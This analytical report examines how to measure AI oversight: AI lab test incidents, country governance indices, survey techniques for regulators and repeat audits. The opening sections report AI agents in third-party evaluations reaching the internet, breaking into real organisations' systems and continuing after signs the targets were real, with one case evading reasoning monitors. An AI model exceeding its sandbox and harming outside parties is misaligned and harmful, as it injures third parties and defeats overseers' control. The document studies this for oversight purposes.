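Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates all four companies' incidents to May, but Anthropic dates its earliest to January and April. Constantin also reports Irregular's statement that it informed the developers in July, while Anthropic says that it informed Irregular. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's message on July 27 led Irregular to check its work for other clients, but neither company says in these accounts that this happened.

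The table can include only incidents that somebody found. Any that remain undiscovered have lasted longer, so these figures probably understate how long incidents typically go unnoticed.

### Why the developers missed them

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's work on monitoring its models had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of test records.

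Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. In the July search, six of 141,006 test runs contained a break-in, and four of the six belonged to the same incident. A review of a random tenth of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and about a 0.3% chance of including runs from all three incidents. More than half the time, a manager who relied on that sample would have seen no break-ins and could have honestly reported that the tests were clean.

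Reading every record would not have been enough either. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They caught the other main incidents but missed the one that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat the target as not real.

Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet access until the July review. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, which left each side with its own idea of how the tests would run. If asked whether the tests were safe, either side might have answered confidently based on an assumption about the other.

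If a legislator had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in mid-June whether any of their models had broken into an outside system during a test, all four would have sincerely said no, unless someone at Google, Meta or OpenAI knew more than these accounts reveal. They would all have been wrong for the same reason, because they used the same contractor, so four denials would have been no better evidence than one.

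The same caution applies to counting the disclosures as four separate warnings. Constantin argues that they reflect one misconfigured test environment, which is a supplier management problem, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would have been evidence about what AI can do. That is a fair correction to the headlines, but Anthropic's September findings limit it. The shared environment explains how the models reached the internet, but not why some of them continued after seeing signs that their targets were real.

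### Who told the authorities

No regulator discovered an incident in any of these accounts. Anthropic's July post names the parties it had notified, including Irregular, the affected organisations and the operators of a public software repository, but it doesn't mention any public authority. Anthropic, Meta and Google may still have reported to authorities privately.

The OpenAI case is the exception, and there the victim, Hugging Face, alerted the authorities. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing, roughly a week after OpenAI's agents reportedly escaped. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that after the news broke, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach. If a law had required developers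 to report such incidents within days of discovering them, the reporting period for Anthropic's April incident would not have started until late July.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, announced that agents in its tests had acted harmfully towards real people and organisations. Ortutay reports that the institute said it had contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That hour does not include how long the agents' activity, which the institute called sustained, had gone on before anyone saw it. Insiders can nearly always supply the response time, and it is usually more flattering than the time before detection.

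### How far a disclosure can be trusted

Every date in the table comes from a company with something at stake. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models entered, so outsiders can't ask them whether they noticed anything. The company did publish the record of the incident that concerned it most, and gave METR access to further records and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Its September corrections are more credible than its July reassurance because they made the company look worse.

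A lack of public disclosures is much harder to interpret. Between the end of July and 18 September, a researcher counting disclosures would have found none for Google, although Google already knew of three incidents. If the Journal had not reported the incidents, the count might still be zero.

Insiders may still have useful knowledge despite these cases. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach could not have counted undetected break-ins, but they could see that nobody was looking for them properly. Newspapers are less likely to report a warning when no breach follows, so we can't tell from this one success how often such warnings are right.

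## What country indices of AI governance measure

Audit counts and incident timelines make it possible to check one law or a handful of companies. Several organisations publish indices that cover whole countries, turning information about each government into scores, tiers or maps. An index built on public documents should not depend on testimony from people who want a bigger budget or fear for their reputation.

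The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* describes a measure of how well prepared central governments are to use AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, bases the scores on governments' answers to its own survey. Germany and the United States have no score because they did not take part. The scores depend on what governments choose to report, even if the OECD checks the answers carefully.

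### How the Global Index on Responsible AI works

The Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition came out in 2026, covers 135 countries and territories and relies mainly on documents. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each dimension, government policy accounts for 60% of the score, the work of civil society organisations for 10%, and background conditions such as the rule of law for 30%.

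On policy and civil society, researchers in each country had to support every answer with a public source, such as a statute, a strategy or a government report. They searched in local languages and archived what they found. A coordinator or regional supervisor checked each submission for gaps, a second reviewer assessed the evidence and the coding, and a central team compared answers across countries. Governments had no say in whether the index covered them.

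This leaves countries little room to praise themselves. Government reports count as sources, so publicity can still help a country, but only if the researcher finds a particular law or programme behind it. Expert opinion still affects the scores for background conditions. The rule-of-law score from the Worldwide Governance Indicators counts for 3% of the index's total, and data from V-Dem and the World Justice Project, two research projects that also rely partly on experts' judgements, count for another 9%.

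Adeleke and colleagues also report a statistical pre-audit, which recalculated the ranking in 47 ways by changing the weights, the scaling and the method of combining scores. Norway stayed first and the bottom of the table barely moved, but the middle was much less stable. China ranks 42nd, with a range of 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranks 77th, with a range of 48th to 79th. These ranges come from the 15 versions closest to the index's own method and leave out each country's best and worst results, so the full uncertainty is larger. The methodology describes the pre-audit as independent, but Daniela Benavente, who is thanked in the index's main report for its statistical review, also co-wrote the methodology.

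All 47 versions start from the same evidence, so the pre-audit tests only whether the ranking is statistically reliable. A ranking could pass without being a valid measure of how well countries oversee AI. Adeleke and colleagues write that the index does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their objectives or how AI affects people's rights in practice.

### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

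The index mostly records *capacity on paper*, meaning the laws, mandates, bodies and plans that documents show to exist. *Capacity in use* is the part that a regulator applies to cases. For example, a statute that lets inspectors demand a company's test records is capacity on paper. If the inspectors demanded such records 40 times last year, that capacity is in use. The violations they found and corrected as a result are oversight performance.

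The scoring rules show how far policy on paper can differ from policy in use. A country can earn up to 22 points on each of 17 policy topics. A binding law earns 12 points, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. The text can earn up to four more points for covering all sectors, following a consultation, providing for implementation and addressing every theme on the researchers' list. Government initiatives earn two points each, for up to three initiatives.

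Suppose two countries each have one binding law against discriminatory AI. Country A's law covers the whole economy and earns every available point. Its government has also run a training course, a workshop and an awareness campaign, but the enforcement body has two employees and has never opened a case. Country B's law covers only hiring and lending, was passed without consultation, names an enforcement body but requires no monitoring, and addresses half the themes. Country B's only initiative is an inspection programme with 50 inspectors, who find 60% of violations.

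| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | 12 | 12 |
| Covers all sectors | 1 | 0 |
| Consultation | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions for implementation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Themes addressed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Initiatives | 6 | 2 |
| Total out of 22 | 22 | 15 |
| Score out of 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Share of violations found | 0% | 60% |

Country B's inspection programme earns the same two points as Country A's workshop, and doubling the number of inspectors would add no points. If B's law applied to companies but not to public bodies, the scoring rules would halve the points for the law, and B's score would fall to 39. If the same pattern held on all 17 topics and the countries were otherwise equal, A would lead by 19 points in the overall index, where the average country scores about 35.

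Funding also has little effect on a country's score. Researchers record whether a policy or strategy provides a budget, which is worth a quarter of a point out of 22, but they do not record this for laws. Britain ranks seventh in the index and would stay there if the EHRC's budget doubled, unless the money paid for a new programme that the researchers counted as an initiative.

Real countries are less extreme than A and B, but the results suggest much of their capacity on paper goes unused. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had a framework on a topic, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. Much of that implementation was light. Among 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had held training courses or workshops, while 28 had independent oversight bodies and 22 had systems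 for monitoring and evaluation.

A country's capacity on paper can also grow without any change in its own agencies. Between the two editions, Adams and colleagues counted 76 cases in which a country gained binding rules on a topic. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of them. It gave 21 countries binding rules at once, whether or not their regulators had hired anyone to apply them.

### Counting actions as well as rules

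The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closer to measuring capacity in use, because some of its criteria require records of action. The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, rated 24 countries on each of 22 indicators, using five tiers from S (highest) to D (lowest). The tiers depend on 130 yes-or-no facts, and adopting a rule does not count as implementing it.

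On the indicator for laws and policies, a country with binding AI rules gets a B. To get an A, it also needs a recorded penalty, investigation or similar step against a specific AI product since January 2024. Country A would get a B, and Country B would get an A if its inspectors had acted against at least one AI product. That would reverse their order in the table.

The requirement is still low, because a regulator meets it whether it has imposed one fine or 500. The results also depend on what countries publish. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, and they chose the 24 countries partly because enough public information was available. About two-thirds of the countries reached the top two tiers for setting and updating standards, but only about a quarter did for reporting AI incidents.

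Chinese institutions wrote most of the assessment, and contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Some contributors had an interest in the results, because China is one of the 24 countries and companies' own transparency reports count as evidence on some indicators. The World Internet Conference published its criteria, so outsiders can repeat the search, and it gave no country an overall score or rank.

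A third comparison, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), examines legal texts in more detail. It covers jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models but have some influence over how people use them, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It records individual provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya had provisions in all four areas, but none in binding law.

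Schwab and colleagues also recorded which bodies had responsibilities under these texts. About four in five had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. They recorded powers "as constituted", not whether a body has the staff, budget or technical skill to use them, so a unit of two officials and a unit of 200 with the same mandate would look identical in the data.

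### What documents can establish

Documents are better evidence of legal powers than testimony is. Some financial regulators in the Cambridge survey said they lacked a clear mandate or legal authority to monitor AI, a claim that anyone with access to the statutes could check. A larger group reported limited expertise or resources, which nobody could check in the same way.

Documents are particularly useful for showing that something is missing. Schwab and colleagues recorded an absence only after a researcher searched every class of source and an outside expert reviewed the findings. They found no provisions on general-purpose AI in South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. Adams and colleagues found that only 18% of countries had frameworks requiring governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems. An official in one of the other countries could sincerely describe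 the government as open about its use of AI, but could not point to a rule requiring this openness.

Regulators may still have power over AI in a country without an AI law. Nigeria fined a bank under its data protection law, and British regulators apply existing laws to AI. The World Internet Conference does not count general data protection or cybersecurity rules as AI rules, so it could place a country that oversees AI well through older laws in a low tier.

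Relying on public evidence can also lower the scores of more open countries. The Global Index reduces a country's score by 4% to 10% if researchers find credible reports that its government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring. They found such cases in 35 countries. A government that lets journalists investigate police surveillance can therefore lose points that it might have kept by silencing them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this bias. A similar bias made countries with complete counts of COVID-19 deaths look worse.

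### Indices that draw on other indices

Some indices combine documents, opinions and the results of other indices. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes an index of how prepared governments are to use AI. According to *Data Critique*, a web page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, an earlier edition combined desk research with the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a World Economic Forum survey of executives' opinions, and the Global Index on Responsible AI. If the Global Index overrated a country, that edition would have repeated part of the error, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is accurate.

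The AGILE Index compared AI governance in 40 countries in 2025, using 43 indicators and several kinds of evidence, including policy documents. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes the index as sharing the consultation-based method of older cybersecurity assessments. That description does not fit well with the index's use of policy documents.

AI indices share ingredients but agree only loosely. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven leading readiness indices that found average correlations of 33% to 47%. Even at 47%, one index accounts for only about 22% of the variation in another. They disagree partly because they measure different things. For example, a country can be ready to use AI in its tax office without being ready to regulate how others use it. A legislator who quotes a country's rank on one index as evidence of its "AI readiness"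 could often have found a very different rank on another.

### Whether national scores reach people

Cybersecurity has a longer record of national scoring than AI governance, and Albayaydh and Flechais used it to ask whether high scores mean that households are protected. They examined the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which assessors have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries. The assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, and use these insiders' testimony to place the country at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic".

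Albayaydh and Flechais read 15 published country reports from 2015 to 2020, covering 14 countries. In 12 of the reports, formal channels for reporting problems existed on paper but were hard to reach, fragmented or little used. This was true even of Switzerland, one of the highest-rated countries, where responsibility was spread over so many authorities that users might not find the right one. None of the reports distinguished the person who controls a device in the home from others it records, such as domestic workers. In the researchers' earlier fieldwork in Jordan, household members and visitors often did not know that smart devices were recording them.

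This is good evidence that a high score does not guarantee protection, but it does not show how closely scores and protection are related. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the gap between institutions and households shrinks or grows as a country's score rises. They did not survey households in the 14 countries, which do not include Jordan. An AI tool made the first pass through the reports and the researchers checked its judgements, but no second person coded the reports independently.

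The evidence of unused channels came from the assessors' reports, which drew on the same workshops as the scores. In the Gambia, participants did not trust the regulator's hotline as a place to report problems. A researcher who looked only at documents would have recorded the hotline as present.

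## Ways to get more accurate answers from insiders

Only by asking did assessors learn that people in the Gambia distrusted the regulator's hotline. Much of what matters about AI oversight can also be learned only by asking people, so the way assessors ask matters. Researchers have developed several techniques for getting more accurate answers. The right one depends on whether the likely problem is a vague question, respondents' differing ideas of what a good score means, fear, overconfidence, or the lack of any reason to be truthful.

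### Asking for counts instead of impressions

An official who is asked "How ready are you to oversee AI?" has to decide what "ready" means, which AI the question covers and which agencies to compare with. Questions about things that can be counted leave fewer of these decisions to the official, who can often answer from records.

| Vague question | Countable question |
|---|---|
| How ready are you to oversee AI? | How many of your staff have run a test on a company's AI model in the past year? |
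| Do you get enough information from companies? | How often did you demand records about an AI system last year, and how often did you receive them? |
| Are your legal powers adequate? | Which investigations did you drop last year because you lacked a legal power? |
| Do you have enough resources? | How many complaints about AI arrived last year, and how many did someone investigate? |

The best evidence for describing each level of a rating scale comes from health ministries. Their self-ratings moved closer to foreign experts' ratings after the WHO did this, although the experts' visits may partly explain the change.

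King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, warn that very concrete questions about a broad concept often make answers more reliable without making them more valid. If a survey asked only how many staff had run a model test, an agency that pays a university laboratory to test models would report none, while an agency whose staff had all run one trivial test would look strong. It is therefore safer for a survey to ask for several counts than for one.

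### Correcting for different standards

Legislators want to know some things that are hard to count, such as whether an agency's investigations are thorough. Researchers have to measure these with rating scales, which people use differently. King and colleagues quote an extreme example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which Kerala has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state but also the highest rate of reported illness, while people in Bihar, where medical facilities are poor, report the least illness. AI regulators' ratings could be skewed in a similar way, because an agency with good engineers will notice weaknesses in its own work that a less skilled agency would miss.

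King and colleagues propose *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented cases that every respondent rates. For AI regulators the method would work as follows.

1. Each regulator rates its own agency, for example from 1 to 10.
2. Each regulator then rates several invented agencies on the same scale. Agency X has two part-time officials who have never tested an AI system. Agency Y has ten specialists who test five systems a year, but only when companies agree. Agency Z has 40 specialists who test 100 systems a year and can demand access.
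3. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so a consistent difference in how two regulators rate Agency Y reflects how they use the scale.
4. The researcher replaces each self-rating with its position among the invented agencies. Three agencies give seven positions, from 1 (below X) through 2 (level with X) and 3 (between X and Y) up to 7 (above Z).

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of its own agency | 5 | 6 |
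| Rating of Agency X | 2 | 5 |
| Rating of Agency Y | 4 | 7 |
| Rating of Agency Z | 8 | 9 |
| Position among the invented agencies | 5 | 3 |

Regulator B gave itself a higher rating than Regulator A gave itself, but B rates generously. B rated itself below Agency Y, while A rated itself above it, so correcting for B's generosity puts A ahead.

King and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below a man in a vignette who could not vote and "suffers in silence". After the correction, the Mexicans had the higher ratings.

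A survey of eyesight in China and Slovakia tested the method for correcting self-ratings against a physical measurement. On an eye chart, the Chinese respondents saw considerably worse. Uncorrected self-ratings showed no significant difference between the countries, but the corrected ones also indicated worse eyesight in China.

The method works only if respondents all understand a description in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to the invented cases. Studies have found that these conditions often fail. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, found that both failed in comparisons between countries among people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, rejected both for a sample of older English people, although a less demanding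 test did not reject the same-standard condition for ratings of mental ability.

Regulators seeking funding would probably break the second condition, because they gain by underrating their own agency but not by underrating Agency X. If Regulator A privately thought it was level with Agency Z but rated itself 5 instead of 8, the method would place it one step below its honest position without correcting the exaggeration.

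Vignettes can work with busy specialists. V-Dem, the research project whose ratings feed into the Global Index on Responsible AI, has included them in every survey of its country experts since 2016. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that often close to 80% of returning experts answer them. But specialists may need the correction less than the public does. *Anchoring the experts* (2014) used vignettes in a survey of experts on political parties and found only limited differences between countries in how the experts used the scale. Vignettes may change AI regulators' answers more, because regulators have no settled idea of what good oversight looks like, whereas political scientists have argued about left and right for generations.

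### Hiding the answers of people who fear disclosure

An official may know the answer and be afraid to give it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only when four conditions hold. They have somebody in mind, such as a boss or a minister. They believe this person could learn or guess their answer and prefers a particular one. They also expect to suffer for giving a different answer. Removing any one of these conditions should remove the bias.

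A *list experiment* is meant to reassure respondents that nobody can learn their answer to a sensitive question. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. Respondents in the first group see four ordinary statements, such as "My agency moved office in the past two years", and report only how many are true. Those in the second group see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My agency closed an AI case last year because nobody could assess the evidence". If the first group reports an average of 1.9 true statements and the second reports 2.2, the difference of 0.3 suggests that the sensitive statement is true for 30% of respondents. The researcher can't tell which respondents those are, except for any who report that all five statements are true.

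Blair and colleagues report that, in a survey after Kenya's 2007 election, the list method and a direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from politicians. But the list method gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted a certain way because of the money. This suggests that people admit more readily to being offered a bribe than to being swayed by one.

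The disadvantage is imprecision. Half the respondents never see the sensitive statement, and the ordinary ones add noise. Suppose that 130 regulators, the number in the Cambridge survey, take part in a list experiment with 65 in each group, and that their counts have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(1/65 + 1/65) ≈ 0.34

or 34 percentage points. An estimate of 30% would be compatible with anything from nobody to 64%. A direct question to the same 130 people would have a margin of at most 9 points. Reducing the list experiment's margin to 10 points would take more than 1,500 respondents. Giving every respondent two different lists, with the sensitive statement in one of them, roughly halves the variance, but this only reduces the margin from 34 points to about 24.

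A list experiment is imprecise, but it can still be the better choice if direct answers are badly biased. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 respondents, a list experiment comes closer to the truth only if the bias in direct answers exceeds about 5.5 percentage points. With 130 respondents, their formula gives a threshold of about 16 points. When they compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions, the bias was typically smaller than 10 points. Those studies mostly concerned the public, and officials with careers at stake may hide more. Even so, a confidential direct question will usually work better than a list experiment in a population as small as the world's AI regulators.

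### Weighting experts by their record

Insiders who speak frankly and without fear can still be overconfident. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a remedy, now known as the *classical model*, which tests experts on questions with known answers before relying on them for questions whose answers are unknown.

Each expert usually answers 10 to 15 test questions, giving a middle estimate for each and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The researcher gives the expert two scores. *Statistical accuracy* reflects how plausible the expert's record would be if the ranges had a 90% chance of containing the truth. *Information* is higher when the ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the two scores multiplied together, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

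Suppose three witnesses answer ten test questions and then estimate what share of violations an AI regulator finds. Each witness's accuracy score, simplified for this example, is the probability that someone whose 90% ranges contain the true answer 90% of the time would miss at least as many answers as the witness did. The cut-off for this score is 0.05, and the information scores are invented.

| | Inspector | Executive | Lawyer |
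|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers outside the witness's range | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.65 |
| Information | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Witness's probability that the regulator finds under 10% of violations | 60% | 5% | 30% |

The executive gave the narrowest ranges, and half of them missed the correct answer. Weighting the three witnesses equally gives an estimated 32% probability that the regulator finds less than 10% of violations. Weighting them by their records raises it to 50%.

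Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, found that overconfidence is common. Across 49 studies on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety, only 133 of 516 experts passed a standard test of statistical accuracy. The differences between experts were not just luck. The researchers shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, which should change little if everyone is equally good. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies.

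In a later version, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest (*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 2020). The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of 49 studies. Its accuracy score was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54), but its ranges were much narrower.

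Earlier tests were less favourable. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes a test by Robert Clemen in which weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Another pair of researchers found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies, but none when they extended the set to 40. Colson and Cooke argue that these tests were biased against weighting, but Cooke designed the method. An independent team, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), tested weighting on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*. They concluded that weights can help but that nobody can guarantee it in advance.

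Much of the benefit comes from simply asking for ranges. Averaging the experts' middle estimates, the usual practice, gave typical errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Errors with performance weights were thus only about 12% smaller than with equal weights. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the average of their middle estimates was 533, but the midpoint of their combined ranges was close to 200. A committee that cannot test its witnesses can still ask each one for a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure, a best estimate, and the chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest figures. Hemming and colleagues report that this format reduces overconfidence.

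Hemming and colleagues say that good test questions draw on the same knowledge as the real questions, are neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard, and preferably concern the future. AI regulators could answer questions like these without looking anything up.

| Test question | Where the answer will come from |
|---|---|
| How many bias audits will New York City employers publish in the next six months? | A count on employers' websites |
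| A university team is about to test 50 hiring systems. In how many will women's impact ratio fall below 0.8? | The team's results |
| How many weeks will your agency's next ten AI investigations take on average? | Case files |
| How many of the agency's AI specialists will leave within a year? | Staff records |

None of these is about undetected violations, so a good score does not show that an official can judge what the agency misses. Agency heads may also refuse to take a test whose results could embarrass them.

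### Rewarding honesty when nobody can check

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a way to reward truthful answers when no records or test answers exist. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of the group will give each answer. The highest scores go to answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 officials say whether their agency could recognise a misleading safety report from an AI developer. Forty answer no, but the group predicted that only 25% would. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so "no" scores ln(40/25) = 0.47 and "yes" scores ln(60/75) = −0.22. Respondents earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

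The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An official who privately thinks "no" will usually expect more colleagues to share that view than an official who thinks "yes" will. The "no" official therefore expects "no" to be more common than the group predicts, and does best by answering "no", even while believing that most colleagues disagree.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the idea by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and people whose pay depended on their scores answered more truthfully.

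The mathematics assumes a very large group whose members begin with the same beliefs about how opinions are spread. A later version, in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019), still assumes those shared beliefs. Twelve agency heads who meet every few months don't fit these assumptions well. Each already knows what several of the others think, so their own opinion tells them little that is new, and each answer shifts the actual share giving that answer by eight percentage points. They could also agree beforehand to all answer "yes" and predict that everyone will. If all the scores add up to zero, as in one version of the method, this would not lower the group's total score. A small payment would also matter less to them than next year's budget.

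The experiment's invented items are easier to adopt than its scoring. A survey could list 15 AI testing tools, five of them invented, and ask an agency which it has used. If the agency ticks three of the invented tools, its other answers are less credible.

### Interviewing officials and executives

Most testimony about AI oversight comes from interviews and hearings with a few dozen people, too few for most statistical corrections. Interviewers can improve accuracy mainly through which witnesses they choose and how they conduct the conversation.

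*Choosing witnesses.* Interviewers often ask one witness to recommend the next, as Wei and colleagues partly did in their study of industry influence. Witnesses tend to recommend friends who share their views, and so their errors. Interviewers can instead list the jobs that would let someone observe the thing in question, such as case handler, records manager or company compliance officer, and find people in each. Hemming and colleagues write that age, experience and the esteem of colleagues rarely identify the person who will judge best. They also report that most of the benefit of averaging people's judgments comes from the first 5 to 12 people.

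*Anonymity.* Promising anonymity should make witnesses less afraid to speak, but only if they believe the promise. The EHRC has only one chair, so calling that person "a senior figure at a small equality regulator" would not hide their identity. Anonymity also stops readers from judging whether a statement went against the speaker's interest. One compromise is to publish each witness's type of employer and any financial stake, and let an independent reviewer see their names.

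Interviewers can ask for the record behind a claim, such as the complaints log or the list of vacant posts. If a witness says that the agency reviews every serious complaint, the interviewer can ask how many arrived last month and who read them. If the witness cannot produce a record, the interviewer can still find out whether the witness observed this directly or heard it from a colleague.

*Opposed interests.* Agreement between two insiders is more convincing when they would gain from opposite answers. In the earlier example of funding bids, one manager's report of a shortage raised its probability from 50% to only 57%. An independent report from a second manager at the same agency would raise it to 64%. The probability would instead reach 89% if the second report came from a finance ministry official who would have to find the money, and who reports a shortage 30% of the time when there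 is one and 5% of the time when there isn't.

Interviewing leaders and front-line staff separately should produce franker answers, because a boss who is in the room may prefer a particular answer and can punish an inspector for giving a different one. Separate interviews also show where accounts differ. If the head of an agency says that staff open every complaint and two inspectors say that they open about half, the interviewer should ask for the log rather than average the answers to 75%.

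The evidence that these practices improve accuracy is mostly indirect. Blair and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people's answers changed with the race or gender of the interviewer. But nobody appears to have tested different ways of interviewing regulators by checking the answers against known facts, so the case for most of these practices rests on reasoning.

### Errors that remain

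Suppose AI companies have persuaded most officials that systems used only in-house pose little risk. Vignettes would adjust for how the officials use the rating scale but wouldn't correct their mistaken belief. A list experiment would hide their individual answers, but they have no reason to lie. The truth serum would reward them for reporting the belief sincerely. Test questions would expose the error only if some of them covered in-house systems, and regulators can't see enough of those systems to write the questions. The companies' own staff could contradict the belief, which is a good reason to interview them.

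No way of questioning officials can reveal violations that left no record, but asking for a range lets them acknowledge the uncertainty. If experienced inspectors think their agency finds somewhere between 5% and 80% of violations, a legislator should prefer that range to a confident estimate of 40%.

Interviewers can ask insiders how many systems the agency checked and, separately, how many they think it should have checked. These questions cannot settle the disagreement over how much oversight AI needs, but they can keep it from distorting insiders' other answers.

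## Ways to test oversight performance directly

Officials cannot tell an interviewer about violations they never noticed. To learn how many they miss, somebody has to check the same companies again, or plant violations and count how many the regulator finds. Auditors in other fields have done both for years, and New York's state auditors recently rechecked the work of a regulator that enforces an AI law.

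### Checking the regulator's cases again

In a *repeat audit*, a second team re-examines the evidence from cases the regulator has already reviewed and compares its findings with the regulator's. The New York State comptroller's office did this for Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

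The auditors covered July 2023 to June 2025, ending in the month Commissioner Mayuga told the City Council about a "culture of compliance". Mayuga may well have believed this, since the department's own review had found one problem in 32, but the repeat audit suggests that the review was a poor basis for that belief.

The audit also complicates Mayuga's testimony that the department was not an expert in AI. The auditors found that its reviewers had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped, or used the department's own enforcement workbook. Some of the weakness therefore came from the department not using capacity it had, which asking about resources would not have revealed.

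The 17 problems are only potential violations, because no court or tribunal has ruled on them. They also concern employers that had published an audit, so the exercise provides no evidence about employers that should have published one and did not.

American nursing homes have a longer record of repeat audits, in which federal inspectors independently re-inspect a sample of the homes that state inspectors have visited. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed the re-inspections from 2002 to 2007. State inspectors had missed at least one serious problem in 15% of them, and in nine states the figure was above 25%, the trade publication McKnight's reported. GAO also found that in about 70% of re-inspections, state inspectors had missed at least one problem at the lowest level of seriousness, most often poor care such as failing to prevent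 pressure sores.

The 70% figure is the share of homes where state inspectors missed at least one minor problem, not the share of minor problems they missed. If every home had eight minor problems, inspectors who found 86% of them would still miss at least one in 70% of homes. If every home had two, inspectors who found only 55% would get the same result. Some of the problems counted as missed may also have begun after the state inspectors left. To measure a detection rate, auditors need to count violations, not just inspections that missed something.

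GAO points out that re-inspections can also catch cases where state inspectors notice a problem but understate its seriousness. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by recording a dangerous failure as a paperwork fault.

### Estimating what both teams missed

A second team will miss violations too. If the two teams work independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many violations both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

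Suppose a regulator finds 12 violations in a group of companies. An independent team checks the same companies and finds 20, including 6 of the regulator's 12.

1. The second team found 6 of the 12 violations known to the regulator, which is half.
2. If those 12 were no easier or harder for the second team to find than the others, the team probably found about half of all the violations.
3. It found 20, so the total is about 40. In general, the estimate is the first team's count times the second team's count, divided by the overlap: 12 × 20 / 6 = 40.
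4. The regulator found 12 of about 40, so its detection rate is about 30%.

The two teams found 26 different violations between them, leaving about 14 that neither found. The regulator's detection rate can be checked quickly because it equals the share of the second team's findings that the regulator had already made (6 of 20).

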